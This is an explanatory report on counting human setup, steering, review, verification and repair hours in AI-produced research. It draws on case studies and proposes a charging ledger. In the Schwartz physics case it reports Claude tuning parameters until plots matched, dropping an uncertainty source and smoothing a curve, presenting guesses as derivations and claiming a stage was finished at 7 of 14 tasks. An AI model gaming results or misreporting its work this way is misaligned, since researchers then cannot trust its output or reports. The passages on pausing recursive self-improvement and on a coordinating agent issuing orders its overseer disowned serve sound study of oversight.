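# Accounting for human supervision, review and verification time in AI-produced research

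## What human time means in AI-produced research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work in some research projects, including searching the literature, writing and running code, deriving formulas, analysing data and drafting papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "autonomous research agent" for a system that runs on a large language model, carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next step within that stage. People still do a good deal of the work. They usually choose the question, write the instructions, step in when the system makes a mistake, read the output and check whether it is right. Accounting for human time means counting the hours people spend on this work and comparing them with the hours the same result would have taken without AI.

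The human share of the time is easy to underestimate because AI output arrives so fast. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how an AI system may produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments, while a researcher may have to read the original sources, reproduce the result or run an experiment before relying on it. (Verification debt is checking that people put off while already relying on the output.) The length of the output is a poor guide to the effort, since a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may need little checking.

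### From question to accepted result

*Vibe physics*, an article by the Harvard physicist Schwartz that Anthropic published in 2026, shows how human time was spent on a physics calculation from December 2025. Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 using only text prompts. The task was to correct the prediction at a point in the distribution of the C-parameter where the standard approximations break down. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris from a collision between electrons and positrons. Schwartz chose the problem as one suited to a second-year graduate student, and was confident of solving it alone.

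*Setup* is the human time spent preparing the task, data, tools and instructions before the AI starts. Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in one prompt, and every leading model failed. So Schwartz asked Claude, GPT and Gemini for separate plans, had the models merge them, and had Claude break the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages.

Once Claude began on those tasks, Schwartz's time went into *steering*, which means prompting, answering, redirecting and choosing between options while the AI works. Claude once said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks, and Schwartz had to send it back. After a crash, Schwartz told it to take one task at a time and stop for inspection after each.

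By the end of the third day, Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz then reviewed it. *Review* is the time a person spends reading output to judge whether it is worth accepting or checking further. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots matched, without fixing the underlying errors. Claude had also dropped one source of variation from a plot of the uncertainties because it considered it too large, then smoothed the curve.

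*Verification* takes more work. It means establishing that a result is correct by rerunning it, re-deriving it, replicating it or checking a formal statement. In Schwartz's project with Claude, the formula on which every later result depended was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz also missed the error at first. Claude fixed it after a short prompt, but Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was at fault. GPT and Gemini helped by checking the calculations too, but Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed terms.

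The last kind is *repair*, the human time spent correcting or redoing faulty AI output. Schwartz spent hours debugging code in which Claude had oversimplified a formula, and went through the draft section by section, having Claude remove repetitions, forgotten passages and guesses it had presented as derivations. Verifying and repairing the results took about a week. The kinds of work overlap in practice. The prompt that fixed the central formula, for example, could count as steering or as repair, so whoever keeps the account needs a rule for such cases beforehand.

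When the paper came out on 5 January 2026, it was already an *accepted result*, meaning one that has passed a stated standard of checking. The standard here was the author's own examination of the calculation. Schwartz gives a single total for the human oversight, about 50 to 60 hours over 270 sessions and 110 drafts.

### Net saving and speed ratio

*Baseline hours* are the human hours the same result would have taken without AI. *Charged human hours* are all the human working time that a rule, stated in advance, counts against the AI-produced result. Two measures follow from them:

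net saving = baseline hours − charged human hours

speed ratio = baseline hours ÷ charged human hours

Suppose an analysis would take a researcher 40 hours unaided and 12 charged hours with AI. The net saving is 28 hours and the speed ratio is about 3.3.

The two measures can rank projects differently. A four-hour task that takes half an hour with AI has a ratio of 8 but saves only 3.5 hours. Both can also show a loss. If checking drives the charged hours on the 40-hour analysis up to 50, the net saving is −10 hours and the ratio is 0.8. (For a whole programme of research, the hours that went into failed attempts belong in the sum as well.)

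Schwartz estimates that doing the calculation alone would have taken three to five months. At 160 working hours a month, that is a baseline of 480 to 800 hours, compared with the 50 to 60 hours of human time counted for the project. By this rough estimate, the project saved 420 to 750 hours, and the ratio of baseline to counted hours is between 8 and 16. Schwartz's own figure is a tenfold acceleration. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, which nobody observed. The conversion to hours also assumes full-time work; if Schwartz would have spent only half of each working week on the problem, the ratio falls to between 4 and 8.

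### Agent runtime, human time and calendar time

Accounts of AI research often report a duration without making clear whether it is agent runtime (how long the AI ran), human time (how long people worked) or calendar time (how many days passed between the start and the accepted result). Only human time belongs in the net saving or the speed ratio, and researchers record it least often of the three.

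*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes a project in which model runtime and calendar time differed. AdaBoost is a standard machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into a strong one by repeatedly reweighting its training examples. In 2012, researchers asked whether those weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang found a counterexample, working with GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 Pro's timed responses add up to 64 hours. Constructing the counterexample took about two weeks of calendar time, and verifying it took more than a month after that.

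The human hours can't be calculated from either figure. A response took 29 minutes on average, and during that time a researcher might wait, work on something else or read the output of another conversation. Wang explored several directions in parallel, so one hour of a person's attention could cover several hours of model runtime. After the models had finished, a person could spend a day on the proof while no model ran. Wang reports that reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models.

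At the other extreme, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which AI agents chose their own research question, did the study and wrote the paper. In the longest run, the first draft was finished 18 hours and 1 minute after the start. The agent spent 6 hours and 18 minutes of that time waiting for a usage limit to reset, so its active runtime was 11 hours and 43 minutes. The human work in the run itself was entering an access key and opening a terminal.

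Dividing human working time by machine running time produces impressive but meaningless ratios. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) presents a system that searches data from wearable devices for possible signs of disease. Reviewers estimated that the equivalent work would take a person 37 days on average, with estimates ranging from 5 to 90, while the system typically runs for 6 to 8.5 hours. Assuming an eight-hour working day, the ratio would be between 35 and 49. The paper warns against reading the comparison as a productivity ratio, and it is right to do so because the divisor contains no human time. Before publication, 85% of the same reviewers would still want validation on independent groups of patients or participants, and 47% would want a review of the code.

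A widely used measure of AI ability can also cause confusion about human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. A 50% time horizon of eight hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours. These baseline hours measure the task's difficulty, not the agent's runtime (agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete) or the time a person would spend supervising and checking the work.

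### Two uses of the count

Counting human time helps show whether AI saves research labour. A laboratory dividing its budget between staff and computing needs to know whether AI frees its researchers' time or moves that time from doing the work to checking it. The count also helps show how much research AI does without people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software that would record how AI researchers divide their working time between primary research, such as writing code and designing experiments, and prompting AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. They would consider a shift from the first group of activities to the second strong evidence that AI is taking over the research.

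A project can do well on labour saving and poorly on autonomy, or the reverse. Schwartz estimated that his project saved hundreds of hours, but it would have ended in a wrong paper without an expert at hand. Labour saving should be judged by the net hours saved, and autonomy by how many human hours an accepted result still needs, however large the baseline was.

Autonomy matters most in research on AI itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that build better AI systems could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, urges governments to prepare ways of pacing such work, including options to pause particular AI research workloads. Proposals to slow down have multiplied since. *We must pressure AI companies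 to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) argues for this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in late November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

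Unlike a fixed delay for every new model, a pause that begins once AI can do AI research by itself requires a measure of autonomy that outsiders can check, because the company that would have to stop is also the one best placed to argue that its AI still depends on people. Without a figure and a cut-off agreed beforehand, regulators and rival companies could not tell whether the pause should begin or check that others were following the rule.

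*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many decision makers regard AI self-improvement as a red line that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. There is less agreement on how to measure it, and Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* still asks how to tell routine AI development from the self-improving kind. Human hours per accepted result is one candidate measure.

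### Why a fall in human hours is ambiguous

Human hours can fall because the AI improved or because people stopped checking. The 40-hour analysis can illustrate both cases, with invented figures for each kind of work.

| Human hours | At first | Later, with better AI | Later, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Steering | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Review | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification | 4 | 4 | 0 |
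| Repair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Charged human hours** | **12** | **8** | **8** |
| Net saving | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Speed ratio | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns have the same total. In the middle column, the AI needs less direction and makes fewer mistakes, and a person still spends four hours confirming that the result is right. In the last column, the AI is no better than before, and nobody knows whether the result is right. That result does not count as accepted under the original standard, so its saving and ratio should not be included.

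Chan, Padarath and colleagues distinguish how much oversight a piece of AI work needs from how much it gets. More capable systems may make fewer errors and so need less oversight. But an organisation can also forgo oversight that it still needs and could provide, because of cost or negligence. Total recorded hours would show the same decline in either case. For reasons like this, the researchers advise reading several metrics together.

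Fujimura's five papers show how hard a figure for human time can be to interpret. Human time during the runs was close to zero, and the agents chose, carried out and wrote up the studies by themselves. But the reviewers were AI models too. One of them reran each first draft from its records. In the longest run, it found that control tests had produced changes as large as the effect the draft presented, and the agent withdrew the claim. Other models, reading only the final papers, rated them at or near the level of a conference workshop. The low figure also leaves out the 13 development runs over which Fujimura revised the instructions, which would ordinarily count as setup. If a specialist had spent two working days verifying each paper, the human time counted per paper would have risen from almost nothing to sixteen hours, even though the agents would have been no less capable.

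If a check was skipped during the research, outsiders often cannot do it afterwards. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

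## Deciding which human hours to charge

Schwartz and Fujimura used different rules about whose time counts, so Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours and Fujimura's near-zero figure don't show which AI needed more help. A team that wants comparable figures has to choose its rule before the work starts, when nobody yet knows which rule would make the result look best.

Which hours to charge depends partly on what the total is for. Hours that the researcher would have spent even without AI cancel out of a net saving, because they appear in both the baseline and the charged hours. In a measure of autonomy, those hours still count if the result depended on them, because the AI didn't do that work.

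### Choosing and framing the question

The case for charging the time people spend choosing research questions is strongest when the account is meant to show how autonomous the system is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. A level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions and runs the experiments, but people still define the broad domain. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems by itself. If a team leaves the time spent choosing questions out of its account, a reader can't tell a level 4 system from a level 5 one.

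Choosing a good question also reduces the time needed for verification later. Schwartz deliberately picked the kind of problem where a supervisor can check every step. A team that counts only verification hours, and not the hours spent finding such a problem, makes its AI look easier to supervise than it is.

The case against counting the hours spent choosing a research question is that often there are none, or they don't affect the result. Many projects take their question from a public list, such as the website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. A researcher working without AI would also have had to choose a question, so this time usually cancels out when calculating the net time saved.

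Hours are also a poor guide to how much the choice of question mattered. During development, Fujimura removed computer science as the set field and added one sentence suggesting societal problems. In the next run, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned such problems, and the chosen topic moved from computer caches to pollutants in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift, but it can't have taken long to write. An account should therefore state who chose the question as well as how long the choice took.

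Time spent framing a question is more clearly chargeable, because an AI can't answer a question whose meaning is unsettled. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that was vaguely worded on the website and whose intended meaning was unclear. At one point, people also thought that one of the AI's outputs relied on a human's mathematical observation. Such a hint might have taken only a minute to type, but it would have ended the claim that AI had solved the problem autonomously. One of those involved then explained that nobody had supplied an observation.

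A workable rule is to charge framing time from when someone starts preparing the question for the AI. Hours spent choosing the question before that can go on a separate line, and also in the baseline if an unaided researcher would have spent them.

### Spreading shared setup over many results

Agent tooling, instructions and test data can serve dozens of results. If the shared setup took *S* hours, the team has *n* accepted results so far, and each result needed another *m* hours, then

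charged hours per result = *m* + *S* ÷ *n*

If setup takes 100 hours and each result takes 2 more, the charge per result is 22 hours after five results and 4 hours after fifty. A team that divides the setup hours by the number of results it hopes for may understate the charge. Dividing by the number of results accepted up to the date of the account avoids this, and the team can publish a lower figure later if more results are accepted.

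There are arguments for two simpler rules. Someone deciding whether to use an existing system once more can ignore the setup time, because it has already been spent. Someone who doubts that the system will ever be used again might count all the setup time toward the first result. Neither rule suits a comparison between systems, since the same tool would seem to need far less human time under the first rule than under the second.

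A run that needs almost no human help can still take a lot of preparation. The instructions for Fujimura's agents included a document of about 7,300 words, two sets of specialised instructions of about 2,400 and 1,800 words, and another 1,600 words for starting the reviewer. There were also 13 development runs and six short trials of the procedure for finding questions. Fujimura gives no hours for any of this work. Spread evenly over the five papers, each eight-hour day of it would add 1.6 hours per paper.

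The setup hours charged to a project need a cutoff, because every project builds on earlier work. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes directing AI agents that produced machine-checked proofs and a chip design. The project began with empty code repositories and the public mathematics library mathlib. It makes sense to charge the hours a team spent building tools for its own AI work and leave out tools anyone can download, since researchers without AI use those too. Hickey's earlier years building formal reasoning systems shouldn't be charged either, but readers need to know about them to judge whether a beginner could get similar results.

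Benchmarks raise the same issue on a larger scale. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) presents 68 open problems that a co-author selected from 652 for their interest and difficulty. That selection is shared setup for every AI model tested on the set.

### Charging failed and abandoned attempts

An AI agent called Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it solved four of them autonomously, with solutions that human experts confirmed as correct and apparently new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the process as screening by AI followed by expert evaluation. Any time the experts spent on candidate solutions that turned out to be wrong was part of the work of finding those four, so charging only the hours spent on the four would greatly understate the human time they required.

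In Wang's work on AdaBoost, 45 of the 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro went to exploration and failed attempts, as did almost 19 of the 64 hours of model time. If each prompt took about the same human effort, counting only the successful route would leave out about a third of the effort spent on prompting.

The best objection to charging human hours spent on failed AI attempts is that unaided research has dead ends too. A baseline of 40 hours might include wrong turns, or it might assume someone who already knows the method and makes none. Hours spent on failures should be charged either way, but the baseline should then include the failures a person would probably have had without AI.

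Charging the hours spent on failed attempts only works if the team can't leave those attempts out. Adamczewski's benchmark prevents this by setting its problems in advance and reporting the results for all of them. Outside benchmarks, people often don't write down what they attempted. Alzahrani (2026), in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, recovered 234,302 activity records from ten months of academic work with an AI agent, but couldn't establish how many pieces of work had been accepted or had failed. Alzahrani recommends naming each intended product before work begins, linking every later attempt and correction to it, recording the human time, and having someone independent decide whether to accept the product.

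### Charging referees, maintainers and outside experts

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes two views of time saved. The count ends when the worker finishes on the "stopwatch" view, but on the "ledger" view it continues until someone uses the output, and it has to be read alongside the errors that got through.

Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in 6. The second analyst looks more efficient if only their own time is counted. On the ledger view, the 28-minute difference is work left for whoever later finds the wrong figures.

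Software maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into a project, are in a similar position when contributors send them unchecked AI code. Contributors can also have to fix their changes after review. In METR's public data on experienced developers, Lijo found that these fixes took 14.9 minutes on tasks where AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes on the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but Lijo could not have made the comparison if METR had stopped recording time at submission.

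Outside help in research is often expert and unpaid. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that the time needed to evaluate an AI contribution depends on the evaluator's expertise and may include consulting another expert. Wang thanks three people for feedback on the AdaBoost solution and manuscript but doesn't report their hours. One of them, Robert Schapire, helped pose the original question in 2012.

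Referees' hours should be counted. Journals also send papers written without AI to referees, so the baseline should include ordinary refereeing. Then only the extra time caused by the AI affects the net saving. Authors can't make a referee keep a timesheet, but a rough figure from the referee is better than a zero.

Outsiders' time should be charged if the stated standard for acceptance depends on their judgement. Later work by people who build on the result shouldn't be charged, because it is their own research. If an accepted result turns out to be wrong, the team should reopen the account and add the hours spent on repair and on any checking the team had put off.

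### Charging time spent learning and watching

People often watch an AI work because it is interesting. Hickey counted 37 hours and 21 minutes of engaged time over just under five days, or nearly eight hours a day. The counting rules helpfully include a separate category for watching without redirecting anything, but Hickey published only the combined total, so readers can't subtract the watching time.

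Charging all the time a researcher spends watching an AI work would add hours to an AI's total just because it was interesting to watch, and those hours would fall as the novelty wore off, even if the AI hadn't changed. The argument for charging all of it is that a researcher at the screen isn't doing anything else.

A fairer test is whether the person was free to leave. If someone has to be there to approve actions or stop a dangerous experiment, the project should be charged for that time. If the AI would have worked just as well with nobody there, the time spent watching should be recorded but not charged. The same applies to waiting for a response.

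Time spent learning to use an AI system benefits later projects, so it belongs with shared setup. Time spent reading about an unfamiliar method in order to judge the AI's output is part of review. If the researcher would have had to learn the method without AI too, the baseline should also include that time.

### Weighting hours by seniority

AI can replace junior labour with a smaller amount of senior labour. Suppose that in the earlier example a junior researcher would have worked the 40 baseline hours, and a senior researcher works the 12 charged hours. If the senior researcher earns three times as much, those 12 hours cost as much as 36 junior hours, and the saving shrinks from 28 hours to the equivalent of 4 junior hours. At four times the wage, they cost as much as 48 junior hours, which is 8 more than the baseline.

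When seniors supervise AI on work that juniors would otherwise do, the project saves wages only if the speed ratio (3.3 here) is higher than the wage ratio. When AI lets a junior researcher do work that used to need a senior one, an unweighted count of hours understates the saving rather than overstates it.

Weighting matters less when the gain in hours is very large. Duraisamy (2026) quotes a second estimate from Schwartz, that the physics calculation would have taken one to two years with a graduate student. One year of the student's full-time work would be 1,920 hours, not counting Schwartz's own time. If an hour of Schwartz's time counts as five of the student's, the 60 hours of supervision count as 300, and the project still saves more than 1,600. Schwartz acknowledges that such routine work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and weighting the hours does not account for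 the loss of that training.

Wage weights vary by country and field, so the same project could show a gain in one place and a loss in another. Wages are also irrelevant to measuring autonomy, which depends on whether the AI still needs an expert. Lijo keeps the price of running an AI in a separate column from minutes because the exchange rate between time and money depends on the setting. For the same reason, a team should report unweighted hours, split by seniority, and let readers apply their own weights.

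### Where three published accounts draw the line

*KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans delivery routes when travel times change during the day. Rascoussier, the lead author and then a PhD student, estimated spending more than 100 hours on the work over about 14 days, excluding pauses. AI agents did much of the programming, debugging and initial drafting. The estimate covers the initial report and first public release, and nobody audited it.

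The count of human hours leaves out the time of the three coauthors who supervised the work, and the effort behind the more than twenty experimental repositories and nearly 3,000 research notes the project drew on. Rascoussier had earlier expected the project to take at least two years of postdoctoral work, or about 3,840 hours at 160 hours a month, which gives a speed ratio of up to 38. Including the notes may not change that ratio much, since Rascoussier would probably have used them without AI as well. But they matter a great deal for assessing autonomy, because the agents worked from summaries of them.

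Omitting the later computing campaigns is more serious. The software issues certificates that a set of routes is the best possible, and the team had to retract some invalid ones, repair the software and derive the certificates again. Hours spent on this after the first release went to verifying and repairing the original work, so they belong in its account.

Fujimura's near-zero figure comes from a much narrower count that covers only the runs themselves, in which a person only set an access key and opened a terminal. It leaves out designing the system, choosing the research area, writing the instructions and planning the evaluation. The evidence supports the claim that the agents needed no research advice once they had started, but it can't be used to calculate human hours per accepted result, because Fujimura recorded no setup hours and no person decided whether to accept the papers.

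In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had obtained a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line. Claude raised the share proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

This result is usually said to have taken a day and a half, which is how long Claude spent coordinating about 60 copies of itself in the successful attempt. That figure measures agent runtime and excludes an earlier attempt in which Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who isn't a mathematician, gave the prompts, which were mostly encouragement after the opening request. He probably spent very little time steering Claude.

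Checking the result took far more expertise. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the paper and wrote a shorter explanation of the proof. Another employee worked with Claude on a version of the proof that a computer could check, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours any of them spent. If each of the five had spent two eight-hour days, their 80 hours would have been more than twice the 36 hours of agent runtime.

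In October, Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reported that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri had confirmed the result with a more intuitive approach and then found something new. He did this work after Anthropic had accepted and published the result, and it was research in its own right, so his hours shouldn't be charged to Claude's proof.

### Reporting two totals from one ledger

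No single boundary suits every purpose, so teams should report two totals. The narrow total includes only the time people spend steering the AI, including on failed attempts, while the wide total includes all human time up to acceptance.

The narrow total is good for comparing AI agents on the same task, or successive versions of one agent, because it shows how much direction each needed while working. The public register of AI work on Erdős problems, which *From Solvers to Research* analyses, labels human involvement only as "significant" or "non-significant", and a narrow total would be more precise. But a team can lower its narrow total by writing longer instructions beforehand or by leaving mistakes for reviewers to find, so the total alone doesn't justify claiming a saving or a high level of autonomy.

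Subtracting the wide total from the baseline shows whether AI saves labour. The wide total also measures how much human work an accepted result still needs, but it takes more effort to collect than the narrow total and depends more on estimates. Comparing the two totals can show where the work went. If the narrow total falls by ten hours and the wide total stays the same, people are spending those ten hours on preparation, checking or repair.

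Many published figures fall between the two. For example, *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) gives one figure for researcher engagement that combines reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting the agent again. That is more honest than counting the prompts alone, but a reader can't recover either total from it.

At the top of the ledger below, the team should write the question, the standard for acceptance and the date it settled the rules. Each person gets a separate row. If nobody recorded the time, the entry should be "unknown", since a blank is easy to mistake for zero.

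| Stage | Person and seniority | Hours | Method of recording | Charged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | | | Estimate made the same week | Wide | A person did it; add to baseline if needed there too |
| Framing and setup for this result | | | Timer | Wide | Only this result uses it |
| Share of shared setup, including learning the tools | | | Total hours ÷ accepted results to date | Wide | Several results use it |
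| Steering, successful attempt | | | Timer and session log | Narrow and wide | The AI needed direction |
| Steering, failed attempts | | | Timer and session log | Narrow and wide | Failures are part of the cost |
| Watching, presence required | | | Timer | Wide | The person could not leave |
| Watching, presence optional | | | Timer | No | The AI did not need it |
| Review | | | Timer | Wide | Someone had to judge the output |
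| Verification by the team | | | Timer | Wide | Acceptance depends on it |
| Verification by outsiders | | | Ask each person | Wide | Acceptance depends on it |
| Repair | | | Timer | Wide | The output was faulty |
| Work after acceptance | | | Note with date | No, unless the result fails | Reopen the account for repairs |
| **Narrow total** | | | Sum of steering rows | | |
| **Wide total** | | | Sum of all charged rows | | |

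## Recording the hours

The ledger has a column for the recording method because the method can change a total as much as the charging rule can. Two teams that agree on which hours to charge will still report different figures if one asks people to recall their week and the other uses timestamps from a log.

### Recalled estimates and time diaries

The easiest method is to ask people afterwards how long the work took. Rascoussier's figure of more than 100 hours for the route-planning software is an estimate by the person who did the work and is not based on a log.

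People can misremember whether AI saved them time or added to it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. At the end, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the times they had written down for each task showed that it had added 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, but the gap between the estimates and the recorded times is still a reason not to rely on memory.

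People also misremember simpler facts. The trial seemed to show that developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, an AI code editor, worked about 25% faster with AI, but that group had only one member. After publication, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was really over 100 hours. Adding their tasks to the group cut the speed-up to roughly zero.

Surveys often ask for a rating instead of hours. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers rated how AI had changed their time on six activities, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). Reviewing code was the only activity they reported spending more time on. The ratings show the direction of a change but not the hours involved, since "much less" could mean one hour less a week or ten. The scale can also miss later changes. In the first round, 81% already said they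 spent less time writing code, which left little room for a further fall to show up in the second.

In a time diary, people record the start, end and activity of each piece of work soon after finishing it. The developers in METR's trial kept a simple version, reporting after each task how long they had worked before and after another developer reviewed the code. Becker and colleagues could check these reports against screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 24% by the reported times and 25% by the recordings.

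If people overstate their time by a tenth both with and without AI, the percentage difference between the two is still correct, but the total hours and the hours per result are a tenth too high. Diaries probably also miss short contacts, such as a two-minute prompt, which are common when supervising an AI agent. Entries written days later are estimates from memory.

### Labelled screen recordings

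Screen recordings show what people did without relying on their memory. METR paid people who could program to watch 143 hours of the developers' recordings, 29% of all the hours worked. They marked the start and end of each activity to within about ten seconds and gave it one of 27 labels. Separate labels covered work with AI, including writing a prompt, waiting for output, reading it, and cleaning up code the developer had kept. According to the labelling instructions, METR would check one submission in ten.

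Labels like these can separate steering from review and repair, and both from waiting. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. A team that counts waiting time only when someone has to be present needs to record waiting separately, not just total hours.

When the screen was motionless, the labellers still had to guess whether the developer was thinking or had stepped away. They had a label for each, but the screen looks much the same whether someone is working out a proof on paper or is away from the desk.

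The labelled hours also probably contain too few long tasks and too little repair, because labelling is slow and METR started with the shorter recordings, and because many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings that were badly broken, that showed forbidden use of AI, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 of 128. This is reasonable for a study of how developers divide their time, but an audit of hours should look most closely at the recordings that disagree with the timesheet.

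### Login time with an idle cut-off

If people work inside one tool, the tool can time them by starting a clock when someone logs in and stopping it after a set period without activity. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to time 13 climate scientists as they wrote a report on the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents with an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Over five weeks the scientists went through 104 versions and logged 46 hours and 33 minutes, with an inactivity cut-off of 15 minutes. The outline took 5 hours and 17 minutes, the separate sections 33 hours and 48 minutes, and the final pass 7 hours and 28 minutes.

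Buck and colleagues describe the total as an approximation that could be too high or too low. It includes some idle time, because a 14-minute break is recorded the same way as 14 minutes of reading, and it omits proofreading done outside the tool.

Either error could be large. If each scientist walked away from an open session four times in the five weeks, and the clock ran for the full 15 minutes each time, 13 of the 46½ hours would be idle. But if each also spent two hours reading papers or drafts offline, the log would be missing 26 hours. The log also leaves out setup, such as collecting about 1,660 papers for the assistant to search.

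The choice of cut-off matters most when people leave sessions open. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. It counted the gap before each of the developer's messages as human thinking time. This time averaged 7.6 hours per session without a cap, but only 1.2 hours when each gap was capped at one hour. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, and 90% were shorter than 20.6 minutes. A cut-off of 15 or 20 minutes therefore leaves most gaps unchanged, but it determines how much of the few long ones is counted, and those account for nearly all the time.

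Human time can also look like machine time in agent logs. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Zhu and colleagues found about 78 hours between commands and their results that the commands' running time did not explain. They suspect that people approving commands account for part of it. Their analysis also treated an agent's next step as a response to a tool, rather than to a person, if a developer sent a message while the agent was still working. Neither issue matters much for their purpose, which was to study the load on computers, but a count of human hours based on the same logs would miss some steering.

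### Activity windows in transcripts

Coding agents save transcripts of their sessions by default, so a team can estimate human time after the event without having asked anyone to keep a record. In February 2026, METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The method works as follows:

1. Find the messages that a person typed.
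2. Divide the day into 10-minute windows.
3. Count every window with at least one typed message as 10 minutes of work.
4. If the person typed in several sessions during the same window, count it only once.
5. Add up the windows for each person and day.

METR then compared these totals with estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

A one-word approval counts as ten minutes under this method, while half an hour spent reading code without typing may count as nothing. The method therefore mainly undercounts review and verification. If agents improve and people type less but read more, the recorded hours will fall even if nobody saves time.

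METR also left out work outside the tool, including work with other coding agents, chat interfaces and AI help with anything but code. It had to assume that "typed" messages came from people, although an agent that starts other agents can write messages that look as if a person typed them. METR checked 100 "typed" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes.

The ten-minute length is a choice, and a different length would change the result. Suppose a researcher sends an agent six messages in a morning, at 9:03, 9:08, 9:27, 9:52, 10:41 and 11:14. She works from 9:00 to 10:00, mostly reading, then for 5 minutes around the fifth message and 10 minutes around the sixth. That is 75 minutes of work on a task that would have taken her ten hours without AI.

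| Window length | Windows with a message | Recorded human time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 50 minutes | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 2 hours | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 3 hours | 3.3 |
| *Actual working time* | | *75 minutes* | *8* |

The same six messages give a speed ratio from 3.3 to 20, depending on the window length. The best length depends on how long each person reads between messages, which changes as agents become able to work for longer without help. A team that uses this method should report its total for at least two window lengths, and should time a few ordinary days by hand to see which total is closer to the measured time.

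### Hickey's record of five days

Hickey measured his engaged time by the gaps between signs of his activity instead of by fixed windows. His project with AI agents ran for 37 days, and he measured the last 116 hours and 40 minutes, including nights. If two signs of activity were no more than 20 minutes apart, he counted the time between them as engaged. A longer gap ended the block of engaged time. This gave 45 blocks averaging about 50 minutes, for a total of 37 hours and 21 minutes, or 32% of the period.

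Hickey points out that the bridging rule counts an ordinary phone call as work. The rule can also undercount work. In the six-message example, it would join the first three messages into a 24-minute block and give the other three no time, unless it also set a minimum for a message on its own.

Hickey first counted 44 hours and 25 minutes. An audit then showed that some of the input labelled as human in the transcripts came from an agent that coordinated the others by typing instructions into their terminals. By comparing these transcripts with the coordinating agent's own, Hickey could prove that 11 hours and 50 minutes of this input came from that agent, including orders he had explicitly disowned.

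The correction lowered the total by 7 hours and 4 minutes, or 16%. This was less than the amount of machine traffic, presumably because Hickey was also active during some of it. He left out another 4 minutes that could have been his or the machine's, and reported them separately.

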